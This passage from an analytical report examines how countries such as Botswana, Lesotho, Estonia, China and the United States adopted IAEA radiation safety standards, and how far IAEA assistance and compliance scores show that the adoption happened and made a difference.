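The clause allows IAEA guidance to enter individual licences without any change to the regulations. But the applicant decides whether to use it, and the choice affects only that applicant. The clause also cannot lower a dose limit for everyone, because the guides are methods of meeting the existing requirements. A clinic could choose to work to a stricter limit, but regulation 99 does not let the Inspectorate require other clinics to do the same.

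Applicants may also adopt any document "listed under references". The sample ends with such a list, and its Article 105 requires the regulator to keep it up to date. Botswana left out Article 105, and the contents page of its regulations shows no list of references. Applicants can still propose other documents if they attach copies of the relevant parts.

Elsewhere, Botswana's regulations make particular IAEA documents compulsory. Anyone transporting radioactive material must classify it using values from the IAEA transport standard TS-R-1, although the IAEA now bases its course for drafters on a later standard, SSR-6 (Rev.1). Anyone estimating doses from inhaled or swallowed material must use a method from "Safety Series No.15", an error for No. 115, the Basic Safety Standards of 1996. The bracketed number next to this reference belongs to the sample's bibliography. Because the regulations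 name specific documents, a newer standard doesn't replace an old one until the government amends the text.

### The limit for the lens of the eye

The dose limit for the lens of the eye helps to date a regulation because the IAEA changed it so much. The 1996 standard allowed workers 150 mSv a year, and the 2014 standard reduced this to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years. Radiation can cloud the lens, a particular risk for doctors who stand beside patients while using X-rays to guide operations.

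Botswana's 150 mSv limit was up to date in 2008, but the standard later changed, and the official list of amendments has no entry between 2009 and 2021. For about seven years after the 2014 standard appeared, Botswana's regulations therefore allowed a worker's eyes to receive 7.5 times the new average yearly limit. A doctor whose eyes received 40 mSv every year would have complied with the regulations but accumulated 200 mSv in five years, twice what the standard permits.

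Vocabulary is a second indication of a text's age. The 1996 standard divided its subject into practices, which add to people's exposure, and interventions, which reduce existing exposure. The 2014 standard instead distinguishes planned, emergency and existing exposure situations. Botswana's regulations define both "practice" and "intervention", and the consolidated text that lists the 2021 amendment still defines intervention. The amendment evidently did not rebuild the regulations around the 2014 standard, though it may have changed the lens limit. Searching for the phrase "emergency exposure situation" could mislead, because it already occurs in the 1999 sample and in Botswana's text.

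Northern Ireland did replace the old limit. The *Dose Limits* schedule in its 2000 regulations allowed 150 mSv a year to the lens of the eye. The 2017 schedule, *Dose limits*, lowered this to 20 mSv a year or, under approved conditions, 100 mSv over five years with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. EU law required the United Kingdom, then a member state, to make the change by a fixed date, while Botswana had no such deadline.

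This comparison also shows a weakness in the lens test. Northern Ireland had the same 150 mSv limit as Botswana without copying an IAEA sample, because European law and the IAEA's standards both followed the ICRP's recommendations. The figure can show which generation of standards a law follows, but not which document its drafter used.

Some headings are more specific. The Ugandan Atomic Energy Council's *Atomic Energy Regulations, 2012* include schedules on "dose limits for exposures incurred from practices" and on guidance levels for medical exposure, with titles that match those of annexes in the 1999 sample. If the contents match as well, Uganda adopted the older wording only a year before the IAEA published model regulations based on the new standard. Regulations under Zambia's *Ionisation Radiation Act* refer to an even older quantity, the "effective dose equivalent", which radiation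 experts had replaced with "effective dose" by the time of the 1996 standard.

A regulation copied from an IAEA standard keeps the version its drafters used, whereas the assistance agreement requires the government to follow each revision. A government could therefore be obliged to apply the newer dose limit for the lens of the eye to staff at a donated machine, while its own regulations still allowed 150 mSv at every other machine in the country.

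The IAEA expected its figures to change, so it put them in annexes to the sample. Botswana likewise has its limits in a schedule to the regulations, so correcting an outdated figure did not require an act of parliament. But someone in a small country with many other laws to maintain still had to notice that the IAEA had changed a figure, draft an amendment and get it through the government.

In a report under the Joint Convention, a treaty on spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste, Botswana's government said it was amending its 2006 Act and its 2008 regulations. The amendments would close regulatory gaps and align the texts with treaties it had ratified or was going to ratify, it said. Treaty commitments may thus prompt a government to update rules it originally took from a voluntary text.

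### Who supplied the wording

The matching passages don't show how the sample reached Botswana. An IAEA adviser may have brought it to a meeting, a local official may have found it independently, or the drafters may have worked from another country's regulations that had already copied it. The final text would be much the same in each case.

The timing suggests a link to IAEA assistance but does not prove one. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to the Republic of Botswana* (2008) records a review mission in Gaborone from 18 to 22 February 2008, so the agency and Botswana's regulator were in contact less than four months before the regulations appeared. But regulations of this length were probably well advanced by February, so the mission itself is unlikely to have introduced the sample.

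Shared mistakes could help trace how the wording spread. If a neighbouring country's regulations also lack the "except" in the clause on emergency workers, one country probably copied from the other, or both used the same faulty draft. If the mistake occurs only in Botswana's regulations, the drafters more likely worked from the IAEA's document or a sound copy of it. Showing whether anyone from the agency took part would still require letters, successive drafts or the IAEA's comments on them.

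The wording is even less informative about enforcement. An undated Government of Botswana page, *Radiological safety inspections*, cites the 2008 regulations as one basis for routine inspections, which may be scheduled or unannounced. This is evidence that officials treat the regulations as working law. The page does not report how many inspections took place or their outcomes, so it cannot show how often inspectors check hospitals or what happens when a hospital fails.

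### Gap analyses

A gap analysis checks a country's law for each requirement in a benchmark. It measures how complete the law is, regardless of where its text came from. A country that wrote its own radiation law without looking at any IAEA model could have very few gaps, and one that copied a model could have many if the benchmark had since changed.

The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, has published such an analysis for Botswana, though it covers the security of radioactive material rather than radiation safety. *Botswana Radiation Protection Regulations* compares the country's legal measures in 2022 with 46 criteria drawn from international guidelines, of which Botswana met 28. It met all three criteria on international commitments and eight of eleven on offences and penalties, but only eight of sixteen on securing radioactive sources.

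This pattern fits a text that its drafters took from a document about safety. The IAEA published its sample in 1999, before the 2001 attacks in the United States and the 2003 code of conduct on radioactive sources, and little of the sample dealt with security. But the total score is hard to interpret because it gives a missing rule on locks the same weight as a missing rule on staff training. A checklist can also miss a faulty clause. For example, it might credit Botswana with a dose rule for emergency workers even though the rule lacks its exception.

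Lesotho had a more basic gap. *Developing Regulation Draft for Radiation Safety in Lesotho* (Tsepo and Shin, 2025) found that the country's Radiation Protection Act of 2018 had no implementing regulations and that the government had never set up a regulatory body to apply it, and concluded that the Act was ineffective. Tsepo and Shin reviewed the Act and compared Lesotho's arrangements with GSR Part 1, the Basic Safety Standards and South Korea's regulatory system. They also consulted ministries and operators, and compiled a list of radiation sources from government and customs records and field inspections.

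Lesotho already had more than 70 diagnostic X-ray machines and five CT scanners, and planned to install linear accelerators for radiotherapy by 2028. The ministries of health and the environment shared licensing without a central register of radiation sources, and the country had no national laboratory to measure workers' doses. Lesotho's radiation law counted as adoption only by the loosest definition, because seven years after the Act, Tsepo and Shin could identify no technical rules under it for an inspector to enforce.

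The study, a short conference paper, lists the main gaps but doesn't compare the texts clause by clause, so readers can't tell which of the IAEA's requirements the Act itself satisfies. Its central finding doesn't depend on such a comparison, because the absence of regulations and of a regulator is a matter of fact.

To fill the gap, Tsepo and Shin proposed separate permits for producing sources, using them at a fixed site and using them on the move. For low-risk devices, a simpler notification would be enough. Inspectors would visit high-risk facilities every year, medium-risk ones every three years and low-risk ones every four. Their plan would give Lesotho a fully working regulator within two to five years.

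The paper came out of a Korean programme in nuclear and radiation safety, and its proposals draw on Korean practice as well as the IAEA standards. If Lesotho adopts the proposals, its regulations could meet IAEA requirements in a form borrowed largely from Korea, so a search for the IAEA's model wording might find very little.

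## What the IAEA's assistance records and compliance scores show

The IAEA has helped more than half of the world's governments with radiation laws or the bodies that enforce them. By its own scoring, most of the countries it assesses now have an adequate regulatory system. The agency counts the help it gives but not the laws that follow, so these figures don't show how many countries passed a law because of that help.

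### The amount of help

In the year to June 2025, the IAEA sent 13 member states written comments on their nuclear legislation, according to the Director General's report *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). It also held 10 meetings with individual governments to discuss such comments, and nine others to brief senior officials and members of parliament. It taught nuclear law at 10 national workshops. Five regional workshops served English-speaking Africa, French-speaking Africa, the Pacific islands, the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and the Middle East.

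Training reaches more countries in a year than drafting help does. Since 2011, the agency has run the Nuclear Law Institute, a two-week course that emphasizes drafting. In autumn 2024 the course trained 64 people from 59 states. A new advanced course in Belgrade that year trained another 33 from 29 states.

The IAEA also helps the regulatory bodies that have to apply the law. Its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports that its regulatory infrastructure projects had reached authorities in 100 countries by the end of 2024, including some that are not IAEA members. The projects included a course for new regulators in Accra, a course on controlling radiotherapy in Kingston and an advisory mission in Bogotá. This work grew out of the 1990s project to upgrade radiation protection, according to a document from the Estonian environmental authority, Keskkonnaamet (2021).

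These figures cover recent activity, which followed decades of earlier work. By 2009, more than 100 states had already received help with drafting. In the latest year, 13 states received comments, about 7% of the agency's 180 members. At that pace, commenting once on every member's law would take about 14 years.

The totals can't be added to get the number of countries helped, because one country can appear in several of them. They also cover different periods, with the figure of 13 states running from July to June and the 2025 review counting 15 requests for legislative reviews in the calendar year 2024. Both figures combine drafts with laws already in force, so a government seeking advice on amending a twenty-year-old statute counts the same as one with its first draft. These totals can't be used to calculate what share of the drafts became law.

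### RAIS+, the software for regulators

The Regulatory Authority Information System (RAIS) is software that the IAEA gives regulatory bodies to manage their work. An upgraded version, RAIS+, launched in 2023. *Why an Effective National Regulatory Infrastructure Is Essential*, by Mroz, Reber and colleagues, lists the records a regulatory body needs to keep, including registers of radioactive sources and radiation-producing machines, workers' doses, staff training, unplanned events and stocks of waste. Without such registers, a regulator can't be sure which premises to inspect.

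How closely the records follow the safety standards depends on the country. Mroz and colleagues, all IAEA staff, write that RAIS promotes a consistent approach to regulation "in agreement with the IAEA Safety Standards". But they add that states can customise it, and that any such system has to match the country's own rules, including how the country categorises sources and authorises their use. So if a country's law departs from the standards, a correctly customised copy of the software will depart from them too.

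The IAEA routinely helps regulators customise the software. In 2018 it sent seven expert missions to train regulatory staff in using and adapting the then-current version, and it supplied five servers. Still, a small regulatory body may keep most of the original settings because it has nobody to change them. The software could then bring IAEA categories into daily licensing work even where national regulations are vague. A voluntary standard could plausibly spread this way, but showing that would require comparing several regulators' records with their national rules.

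More than 80 member states had expressed interest in RAIS+ by September 2024, and more than 40 had officially asked for help installing it. The agency sent missions to Jamaica, New Zealand and Ethiopia that year to set up the system or advise on its use, so the interest isn't limited to poor countries. But a request for software is weak evidence of regulation. A regulatory body could install RAIS+ and enter very little, or record inspections that were brief and led to no action.

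### How RASIMS scores a country

RASIMS, the agency's database of national safety arrangements, holds a profile of each participating country and mainly serves states that receive technical assistance. The IAEA's *Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS)* page lists the subjects that a profile covers:

- the regulatory infrastructure
- protection of workers
- protection of patients
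- protection of the public and the environment
- education and training
- transport

A separate system, EPRIMS, covers preparations for emergencies.

National officials enter the information for each subject. A government-appointed coordinator then endorses it, and an IAEA technical officer reviews it. Officials also upload supporting evidence, according to the IAEA's information sheet for a June 2026 workshop in Vienna, *Workshop for Radiation Safety Information Management System Coordinators* (2026). Users need a password and can see only their own country's information, so officials in one country can't check how the agency treated similar evidence from another.

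The 2025 review reports three levels of compliance with the safety standards: "satisfactory", "good" and "very good". Neither the RASIMS page nor the workshop sheet defines them, so it is unclear whether a country with sound regulations but only two inspectors would count as satisfactory, or whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The published figure also covers only regulatory infrastructure. A country could score well on it while its hospitals protected patients poorly, because the profile covers patient protection separately.

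Both sides have a stake in the scores. The agency consults RASIMS before it approves project proposals and before it buys radiation sources, so officials who want a radiotherapy machine have a reason to present their system favourably. The IAEA's reviewer has a reason to be strict, since an accident with a machine the agency supplied would reflect badly on it. But the reviewer also works for the organisation that provided much of the help, and a good score makes that help look successful. The scores are therefore not independent evidence of what the assistance achieved, though these incentives don't show that the scores are too high.

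Emergency planning shows how a practical test can add to a self-assessment by measuring what officials do, rather than how they describe their arrangements. In EPRIMS, countries gave themselves their highest marks for emergency infrastructure and some of their lowest for staffing, according to the IAEA. When the agency sent test messages to countries' emergency contact points in 2024, only 42% confirmed them, down from 51% the year before. The two results may not cover the same countries, and an office that ignores a test might still respond to a real accident.

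### What share of countries meets the standards

According to the 2025 review, 88 (79%) of the 112 member states with a published RASIMS profile had a regulatory infrastructure that was satisfactory or better.

The result depends a good deal on which countries are counted. The Vienna Group of Ten, governments that submit joint papers to meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, put the number of IAEA members that have taken part in technical cooperation at 146.

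| Countries counted | Number | Share at satisfactory or better | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with a published profile | 112 | 79% | Leaves out every country without one |
| Members that have taken part in technical cooperation | 146 | 60% | Treats participants without a profile as failing |
| All IAEA members | 180 | 49% | Also treats rich countries outside the system as failing |

Some of the 68 members without a published profile will be countries such as the United States, France and Japan, which have large regulators of their own and never signed an assistance agreement. Others may be recipients that haven't finished their profiles, possibly because their regulatory bodies are short of staff. If the scores themselves are right, the share of all members with satisfactory systems is between 49%, if none of the 68 have them, and 87% (156 of 180), if all of them do.

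Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In its 2023 review, the IAEA reported that 80% of the member states it had evaluated were satisfactory or good. The later figure was 79%, although the agency also reports that 12 countries improved their profiles in the latest year. The percentage can fall without any country getting worse if the group grows. For example, if 80 of 100 countries pass in one year and 12 more then publish profiles, of which eight pass, the total becomes 88 of 112, or about 79%. The two reviews also describe their groups differently, as countries "evaluated" in one and countries with a "published" profile in the other. The agency gave no figure for countries whose profiles had deteriorated, so the 12 improvements can't be read as a net gain.

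### Governments that already meant to legislate

Even a perfectly accurate compliance score would not show whether the assistance caused the compliance, because many governments that ask for help have probably already decided to legislate.

Some of the agency's programmes openly select for commitment. In 2024 it set up a school for officials who write national policy documents on radiation safety. The school admits only countries that are already drafting such a document and are committed to finishing it. If most of them finish, that will partly reflect the entry rule. The agency also treats requests as a sign of intent, writing in its 2025 review that the 15 requests for legislative reviews "showed the commitment of Member States" to stronger legal frameworks.

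The Nuclear Law Institute has no such rule, but some of its participants come from countries where a law is already under way. The IAEA's *Nuclear Law Institute* (2024) quotes one 2024 participant, a committee secretary from the Philippine Senate, as saying that the Philippines was already adopting a comprehensive nuclear law. What she learned may have improved the bill, but it can't have been the reason the Philippines decided to have one.

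A participant from El Salvador called the course a continuation of the IAEA's help with the country's nuclear legislation. In the same year, El Salvador joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety and a convention on liability for nuclear damage. The assistance may have prompted it to join the treaties, or a decision to join them may have created the need for assistance. A wish to expand the use of nuclear technology could also have led to both. The agency's records would look much the same in all three cases.

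Assistance can make a difference even if the countries that request it already plan to legislate. A ministry may intend to legislate but have no lawyer who knows the subject, so its draft stalls for years. Outside advice could then decide whether the law passes.

### How a study could test the effect

The agency's annual reports list activities and scores. To test whether assistance causes legislation, a researcher would need to compare when each country first received legislative help with when it enacted its radiation law, and include countries that had no help. The agency's files should contain the dates of assistance, and national law gazettes should contain the dates of enactment.

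The comparison would start with countries that had no radiation law in some early year, such as 1990. For each later year, the researcher would calculate what fraction of the countries still without a law passed one, separately for those that had received help and those that had not. Suppose that in one year 6 of 40 assisted countries (15%) passed a law, compared with 2 of 50 unassisted countries (4%). Assisted countries would then be almost four times as likely to pass one. Comparing countries within the same year would also remove the influence of events that affected all of them, such as a 1998 resolution in which the IAEA's General Conference urged every government to ensure effective control of radioactive sources.

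It would not remove the influence of governments' existing intent to legislate. The 6 countries might have asked for help because their bills were nearly ready. The researcher could check this by recording when each government began drafting, and by accounting for the treaties it was joining, the equipment it wanted and the help it received from other donors.

There are also few suitable unassisted countries left to compare. The IAEA had already helped more than 100 states by 2009, and many of those it never helped are likely to be rich countries whose laws are decades old, which makes them a poor comparison for a country writing its first law. It would be more useful to compare countries that received help early with similar countries that received it late, especially where the government did not choose the delay.

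Waiting lists might provide such delays. The agency has met requests for RAIS+ "with the available resources", which suggests that some regulatory bodies had to wait. If it served them in the order they applied, those still waiting would show how regulators that want the software perform without it. But if the best-prepared countries went first, the comparison would again mix the software's effect with that of preparation. The same method would work for legislative reviews, if the agency has ever had to postpone them.

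The language of training could also help show whether training affects when countries pass laws. The agency has been translating its advanced nuclear law course into French and Spanish, and ПРАЙМ's *МАГАТЭ провело первый курс подготовки по ядерному праву на русском языке* (2026) reports that it held the first one in Russian in November 2026. Officials who work in Russian gained access later than those who work in English, probably for reasons that had little to do with any one country's legislative plans. But a single course for a few officials per country may change the dates of laws too little to detect.

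The date of a law is also only one outcome. Assistance might bring the text closer to the standards without changing the date, which the researcher could measure by comparing wording, as with Botswana's regulations. Testing whether regulation improved would require a measure that the IAEA did not produce. One candidate is the data published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, which assessed policies on the security of radioactive sources in 175 countries and Taiwan (NTI, 2020). But these data cover protection against theft more than everyday safety, and a single assessment can't show a country's arrangements before it received help. For that, a researcher would need older records from the countries themselves, such as inspection reports, workers' doses and lists of lost sources, and the countries that most needed help are the least likely to have kept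 them.

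## Countries that adopted the standards with and without help

Britain and the United States have used IAEA recommendations in their own nuclear rules without the agency's help, so a country doesn't need assistance to adopt them. Estonia and China got help with nuclear laws they have since passed, but both had begun drafting before the agency commented. The help may still have improved the wording or saved time, and Estonia has the best records for checking this.

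| Country | IAEA help | Drafting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Desk review, 2024; mission, 13–17 January 2025 | Study to prepare a draft, 2023; bill, 19 March 2026 | Passed 17 June 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| China | Meeting, 14–18 October 2024; mission, 26–30 May 2025 | Public consultation, 2018; first reading, April 2024 | Passed 12 September 2025; took effect 15 January 2026 |
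| Ethiopia | No drafting help announced | Consultation on draft rules, August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Philippines | Training for a Senate official, autumn 2024 | Bill already under way in 2024 | Passed in September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | None mentioned | Regulator compared its principles with the standards | Guidance for assessing nuclear sites |
| United States | None mentioned | Voluntary code, revised in 2003 | Statute in 2005, regulations in 2013 |

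### Estonia's law for a first reactor

Estonia already had a radiation law for hospitals and industry, but no law for nuclear power plants and no authority to license them. It had little need for either until a private company, Fermi Energia, began studying small reactors in July 2019. The company chose a 300-megawatt design in February 2023 and hopes to start the first of two reactors in the second half of 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law* (2026).

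In November 2020, Estonia's government ordered ministries to set up a working group on nuclear energy. The group worked through the 19 topics in an IAEA guide for countries considering nuclear power, according to the government's statement of legislative intent, *Tuumaenergia ja -ohutuse seaduse eelnõu väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2025). The climate ministry published a study meant to support the group and to prepare a draft nuclear act in case Estonia decided to go ahead (Kliimaministeerium, 2023). In October 2023, an IAEA team reviewed the country's preparations and made 12 recommendations and suggestions on eight of the 19 topics (Kliimaministeerium, *Rahvusvahelise Aatomienergiaagentuuri (IAEA) 23-30.10.2023 INIR-missiooni tulemused*, 2023). In June 2024, parliament voted to support preparations for nuclear energy and a suitable legal framework.

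The agency's legislative help came after these steps. During 2024 its lawyers compared the draft with its standards and guidance, and with the treaties that Estonia had joined or might join. They discussed their comments with the Estonian drafters in January 2025. Rene Lauk, a ministry lawyer in the drafting group, said the support contributed significantly to the quality of the work. But the IAEA's account of the mission doesn't include any clause that changed or the date of Estonia's request.

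The bill's explanatory memorandum, *Tuumaenergia ja -ohutuse seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* by Jaska, Tohver, Šaitor and colleagues (2026), shows some borrowing from the IAEA. Estonian had no settled equivalents for some technical terms, so the drafters adapted definitions from the IAEA's glossary to Estonian law. Officials also relied partly on the agency's standards to estimate how long processing licences would take. They expected a construction licence to take about 30,770 working hours, and set the fee at €2 million. But the glossary and the standards are public, so the drafters could have used both without a mission.

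Other provisions came from binding law. One clause forbids officials from cutting a safety assessment short to save time or money. Jaska and colleagues trace it to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Estonia joined in 2006, and to a directive of Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. The same directive requires member states to have an independent regulator, regular safety assessments and emergency plans. Estonia had applied the directive only in general terms because it had no nuclear plants. Building one would require a much fuller law, whether or not the IAEA offered help.

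At least one change in the plans was a domestic political choice. The statement of intent questioned whether each new plant should still need parliament's consent, since passing the act would already be a decision in favour of nuclear energy. But parliament amended the bill to require its approval for building a plant.

The rules on compensation for nuclear damage are harder to trace. In January 2025 the IAEA team explained the benefits of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a treaty that provides extra funds after an accident. Three months later, the statement of intent concluded that Estonia had to join either that convention or a 1997 update of the liability treaty it already belonged to. The mission may have influenced this advice, but the reason given in the statement was that international standards had changed after accidents such as the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan.

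A researcher could settle some of these questions by comparing the 2023 draft, the IAEA's comments and the final act. If the act includes a clause that the draft lacked and the IAEA requested, the help probably made a difference. If most of the IAEA's requests concerned duties that Estonia already had under EU law, the help probably added less, although it could have caught omissions before the bill reached parliament.

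Estonia needed the law because of the planned reactor and its treaty duties, which also determined much of what the law had to cover. The assistance agreement can't explain the law's timing, because it had been in force since 2001. The record doesn't rule out that the reactor's supplier also wanted a credible licensing system.

Estonia's parliament passed the act by 63 votes to 10. *Samm tuumajaama poole* (Tähismaa, 2026) reported that the act brings safety standards based on EU and IAEA requirements into national law. So transposition is well advanced, although the act still needs 27 ministerial regulations to fill in the details.

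Estonia still had no competent authority for nuclear safety in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia allocates 2.2 million euros to build nuclear regulator* (2026). The government plans to give the job to its consumer protection and technical authority, TTJA, which intends to start with 13 specialists and reach about 40 over four years. The explanatory memorandum had estimated that it would need about 59. By November, the search for a plant site had narrowed to three locations in one municipality, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia narrows search for nuclear power plant location* (2026), but the regulator wasn't due to begin work until January.

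The government has also proposed changes to protect TTJA's independence. Under the bill described in *Eesti valmistab ette sõltumatu tuumaregulaatori tööd* (Tähismaa, 2026), the climate ministry would make safety policy and the economy ministry would organise the work of regulation. The article presents this as a way to separate safety regulation from preparations for nuclear power. But in June the economy ministry was preparing the first planning documents for the plant, so the separation may depend heavily on the legal guarantees for TTJA's decisions.

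### China's three drafts

China had been planning an atomic energy law for about thirty years. The legislature included it in its five-year plan of the mid-1990s and in several later ones, according to *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a page on NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation. The government consulted the public on a draft in autumn 2018, and the legislature gave the bill its first reading in April 2024.

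Chinese officials visited Vienna that October, at their government's request, to discuss parts of the draft, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening China's National Nuclear Legal Framework and Future Cooperation in Nuclear Law*. The second reading followed in April 2025. In May, IAEA lawyers held meetings in Beijing and taught more than 60 people in the agency's first national course on nuclear law in China. The legislature passed the law at its third reading in September.

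Chen Guogang, an official of the legislature's legal commission, called the agency's support "instrumental" in strengthening the legal framework. The IAEA's account of the May mission quotes him but doesn't describe what the support changed. He was also looking forward to more help with laws on radioactive waste and liability, which gave him some reason to praise the agency.

The published drafts show changes after each contact with the agency. The first draft defined atomic energy as energy released by fission, fusion or "nuclear transitions". The second draft, six months after the Vienna meeting, replaced "nuclear transitions" with "decay", and the enacted law kept that wording. An IAEA lawyer may have suggested the change, but a Chinese physicist could easily have done so too.

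The second draft also added a call for a "rational, coordinated and balanced" concept of nuclear security. President Xi Jinping had used that phrase in 2014, so it almost certainly came from domestic politics. A change that appeared after the Vienna meeting therefore didn't necessarily result from the meeting.

Larger additions raise the same difficulty. The second draft added provisions on emergency plans and drills, and a national committee to coordinate the response to accidents, according to China Daily's *Atomic energy draft law submitted for review* (2025). The third draft, written after the May mission, required operators to protect nuclear facilities from cyberattacks. An official told legislators that such attacks were a significant risk, according to China Daily's *Draft law highlights cybersecurity in operation of nuclear facilities* (2025). The IAEA publishes guidance on both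 emergencies and cyberattacks, but they are obvious concerns for any country with dozens of reactors.

The official reasons for the law were mostly domestic. Zhang Kejian (2024), the head of China's atomic energy authority, told the legislature that the country had more than ten major nuclear laws and regulations but no basic law to tie them together. He also argued that nuclear powers generally had such a law, and that passing one would preserve China's image as a responsible nuclear power. A government concerned about that image might study foreign laws and international standards even if nobody offered to help.

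Plans for more reactors are a plausible motive for this law, since Zhang linked it to the industry's rapid growth. A first reactor can't be the explanation, because China already had a large nuclear industry and was building almost half of the world's new reactors. Demands from a foreign supplier are unlikely for the same reason. Treaty membership may have influenced the law's content, but China had joined nuclear treaties well before and had evidently managed without such a law.

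The Atomic Energy Law is also weak evidence about the safety standards, because much of what they cover was already in Chinese law. China adopted a separate Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017, seven years before the Vienna meeting, with chapters on nuclear facilities, waste, emergencies and inspections. The Atomic Energy Law's 62 articles deal with research, the fuel cycle and trade as well as safety.

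### Ethiopia and the Philippines

Ethiopia is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 its technology authority consulted government agencies and professional associations on draft rules for nuclear installations, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Strengthens Regulatory, Legal Framework for Nuclear Energy Utilization* (2026). The drafts cover the choice of sites, natural and man-made hazards, public safety and emergencies. The authority's head, Solomon Getachew, said the drafts strictly followed global standards.

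The Ethiopian authority named the American and Russian nuclear regulators among its partners for training and technical cooperation. It didn't mention drafting help from the IAEA, although Ethiopia had told the agency that it intended to use nuclear power, and the agency had advised on the country's licensing software. Ethiopia may therefore be adopting international standards with help from other countries' regulators rather than the IAEA. Those regulators apply their own national rules, so the Ethiopian text could follow American or Russian practice where it differs from the IAEA's.

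Ethiopia gives a planned power plant as its reason for the rules. Russia also exports reactors, so a potential supplier's wishes could matter too. Comparing the draft's wording with IAEA, American and Russian texts might show which one the drafters used, as it did for Botswana. Until the rules are final, Ethiopia's case provides little evidence about whether any of this help leads to adoption.

The Philippines enacted its statute in September 2025, but its case is a less useful test because the bill was already under way when a Senate official attended the IAEA's Nuclear Law Institute in autumn 2024. Finding out whether her training changed the wording would require comparing successive versions of the bill.

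### Britain and the United States

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, used the IAEA standards as a benchmark when it revised its Safety Assessment Principles and the more detailed guides that go with them. Its inspectors use the principles to judge whether a nuclear site is safe enough. Because the IAEA standards are only a benchmark, ONR can still keep a British rule that differs from them but protects people equally well. The principles are guidance for the regulator, not an act of parliament, so a search of British statutes could miss the IAEA's influence.

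Britain also helps to write the standards it uses. ONR collects British comments on IAEA drafts and sends feedback through the country's committee members. When it later compares its own principles with the finished standards, it is partly comparing them with text its own experts helped to shape. This makes adoption easier for Britain than for a small country that had no one on the committee.

According to ONR, the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) also drew on the IAEA standards for its safety reference levels, a set of shared expectations for nuclear plants. A regulator that adopts those levels indirectly adopts some IAEA content. Estonia plans to build up cooperation with WENRA, so even an assisted country like Estonia can receive the standards through channels other than assistance.

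The clearest example in the United States is the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, a voluntary IAEA text, though not one of the safety standards. It grew out of concern over accidents with poorly controlled sources, including one that killed several people in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. The IAEA approved the code in 2000. After the attacks of September 2001, governments worried that someone might steal a source to make a weapon that spreads radioactive material, and they agreed on a stronger version in 2003.

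The United States made a political commitment to the code. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress adopted the code's central elements and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue matching requirements. The NRC first sent binding orders to licence holders, then in 2013 added permanent rules for the two most dangerous categories of source to the federal regulations, as 10 CFR Part 37. The requirements also applied to users whom individual states regulate on the NRC's behalf.

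The United States, which has no assistance agreement with the IAEA, thus turned a voluntary code into a statute, then orders, then regulations. The code created no treaty obligation, and plans for a reactor were irrelevant because it covers radioactive sources in places such as hospitals and factories. Pressure from a foreign supplier is also very unlikely, because the United States has a large nuclear industry of its own. Fear of terrorism best explains the timing, and Congress might well have tightened controls without the code, in which case the code supplied much of the content of the new rules but was not the reason for them.

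### What the cases can exclude

The table sets out how well the other explanations fit each case.

| Country | Reactor plans | Supplier's demands | Treaty or EU duties | Accident or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Main reason | Possible | Important | Affected plans for liability |
| China | Expansion possible, first reactor excluded | Unlikely | Don't explain the timing | Not among Zhang's reasons |
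| Ethiopia | Main reason | Possible | Unknown | Not among the stated reasons |
| United Kingdom | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Unknown |
| United States (code) | Excluded | Very unlikely | Excluded for the code itself | Likely reason for the timing |

Britain and the United States adopted IAEA texts without assistance, so assistance is not always necessary. It may still help elsewhere, since both countries had experienced regulators, lawyers who knew the subject and a say in the international texts. Comparing Britain with Estonia therefore cannot separate the effect of assistance from the effects of wealth, long experience and influence at the IAEA.

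In the assisted cases, work on the law began before the IAEA commented. Estonia already had a study under way to produce a draft, and China's bill had already reached the legislature. But Estonia used an IAEA guide from the beginning of its planning, so the agency's publications probably shaped the project well before the agency's lawyers read the bill. Publications are much cheaper than missions, so if they account for most of the influence, the case for sending experts is weaker.

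Drafting help is likely to matter most where few people can do the work. Six people are listed as having written Estonia's 133-section bill and its memorandum of more than 180 pages, and they could also draw on the commissioned study, EU directives and colleagues at other agencies. Lesotho had much less to draw on, and seven years after passing its act it still had no regulations under it. An outside expert who spent a few weeks on those regulations could plausibly save years there, whereas in China the same expert would be one adviser among many.

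However, even a government with plenty of people able to write a rule can be slow to adopt one. The United States took about ten years after the revised code to issue permanent regulations, although the NRC's orders imposed controls sooner. A government's priorities and procedures can delay a rule, and the IAEA can do little about either.

Assistance may also affect how literally a country adopts the standards. British officials could compare each recommendation with an established national rule and decide which to keep. For a country with no existing regulations, adopting a ready-made text is the quickest way to fill the gap. The country could end up with more complete regulations than it would have written alone, but also with provisions that nobody has adapted to local conditions, as happened with parts of Botswana's text.

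## What review missions and surveys found in practice

Adopting the IAEA's standards has proved easier than enforcing them. Foreign experts who review national regulators repeatedly find too little independence, too few trained staff and missing regulations. Interviews in hospitals suggest that some radiation workers know the safety rules but don't always follow them. Much of this evidence comes from governments that agreed to a review or from workers describing their own behaviour, and none of it measures whether IAEA help reduced radiation doses or prevented accidents.

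### How an IRRS mission works

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Republic of Lithuania* (2026) documents one IRRS review in detail. These missions assess a country's regulatory system and don't certify that any reactor or hospital is safe. Lithuania is dismantling its closed nuclear power plant at Ignalina. The State Nuclear Power Safety Inspectorate (VATESI) regulates nuclear sites, and the Radiation Protection Centre (RSC) regulates all other uses of radiation, including in hospitals.

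| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | The government requests a mission |
| 21–22 October 2025 | The team leader and an IAEA coordinator agree the scope with both regulators |
| By March 2026 | The regulators assess themselves against the standards and send the results to the team |
| 18–29 May 2026 | The team visits Lithuania |
| July 2026 | VATESI publishes the report |
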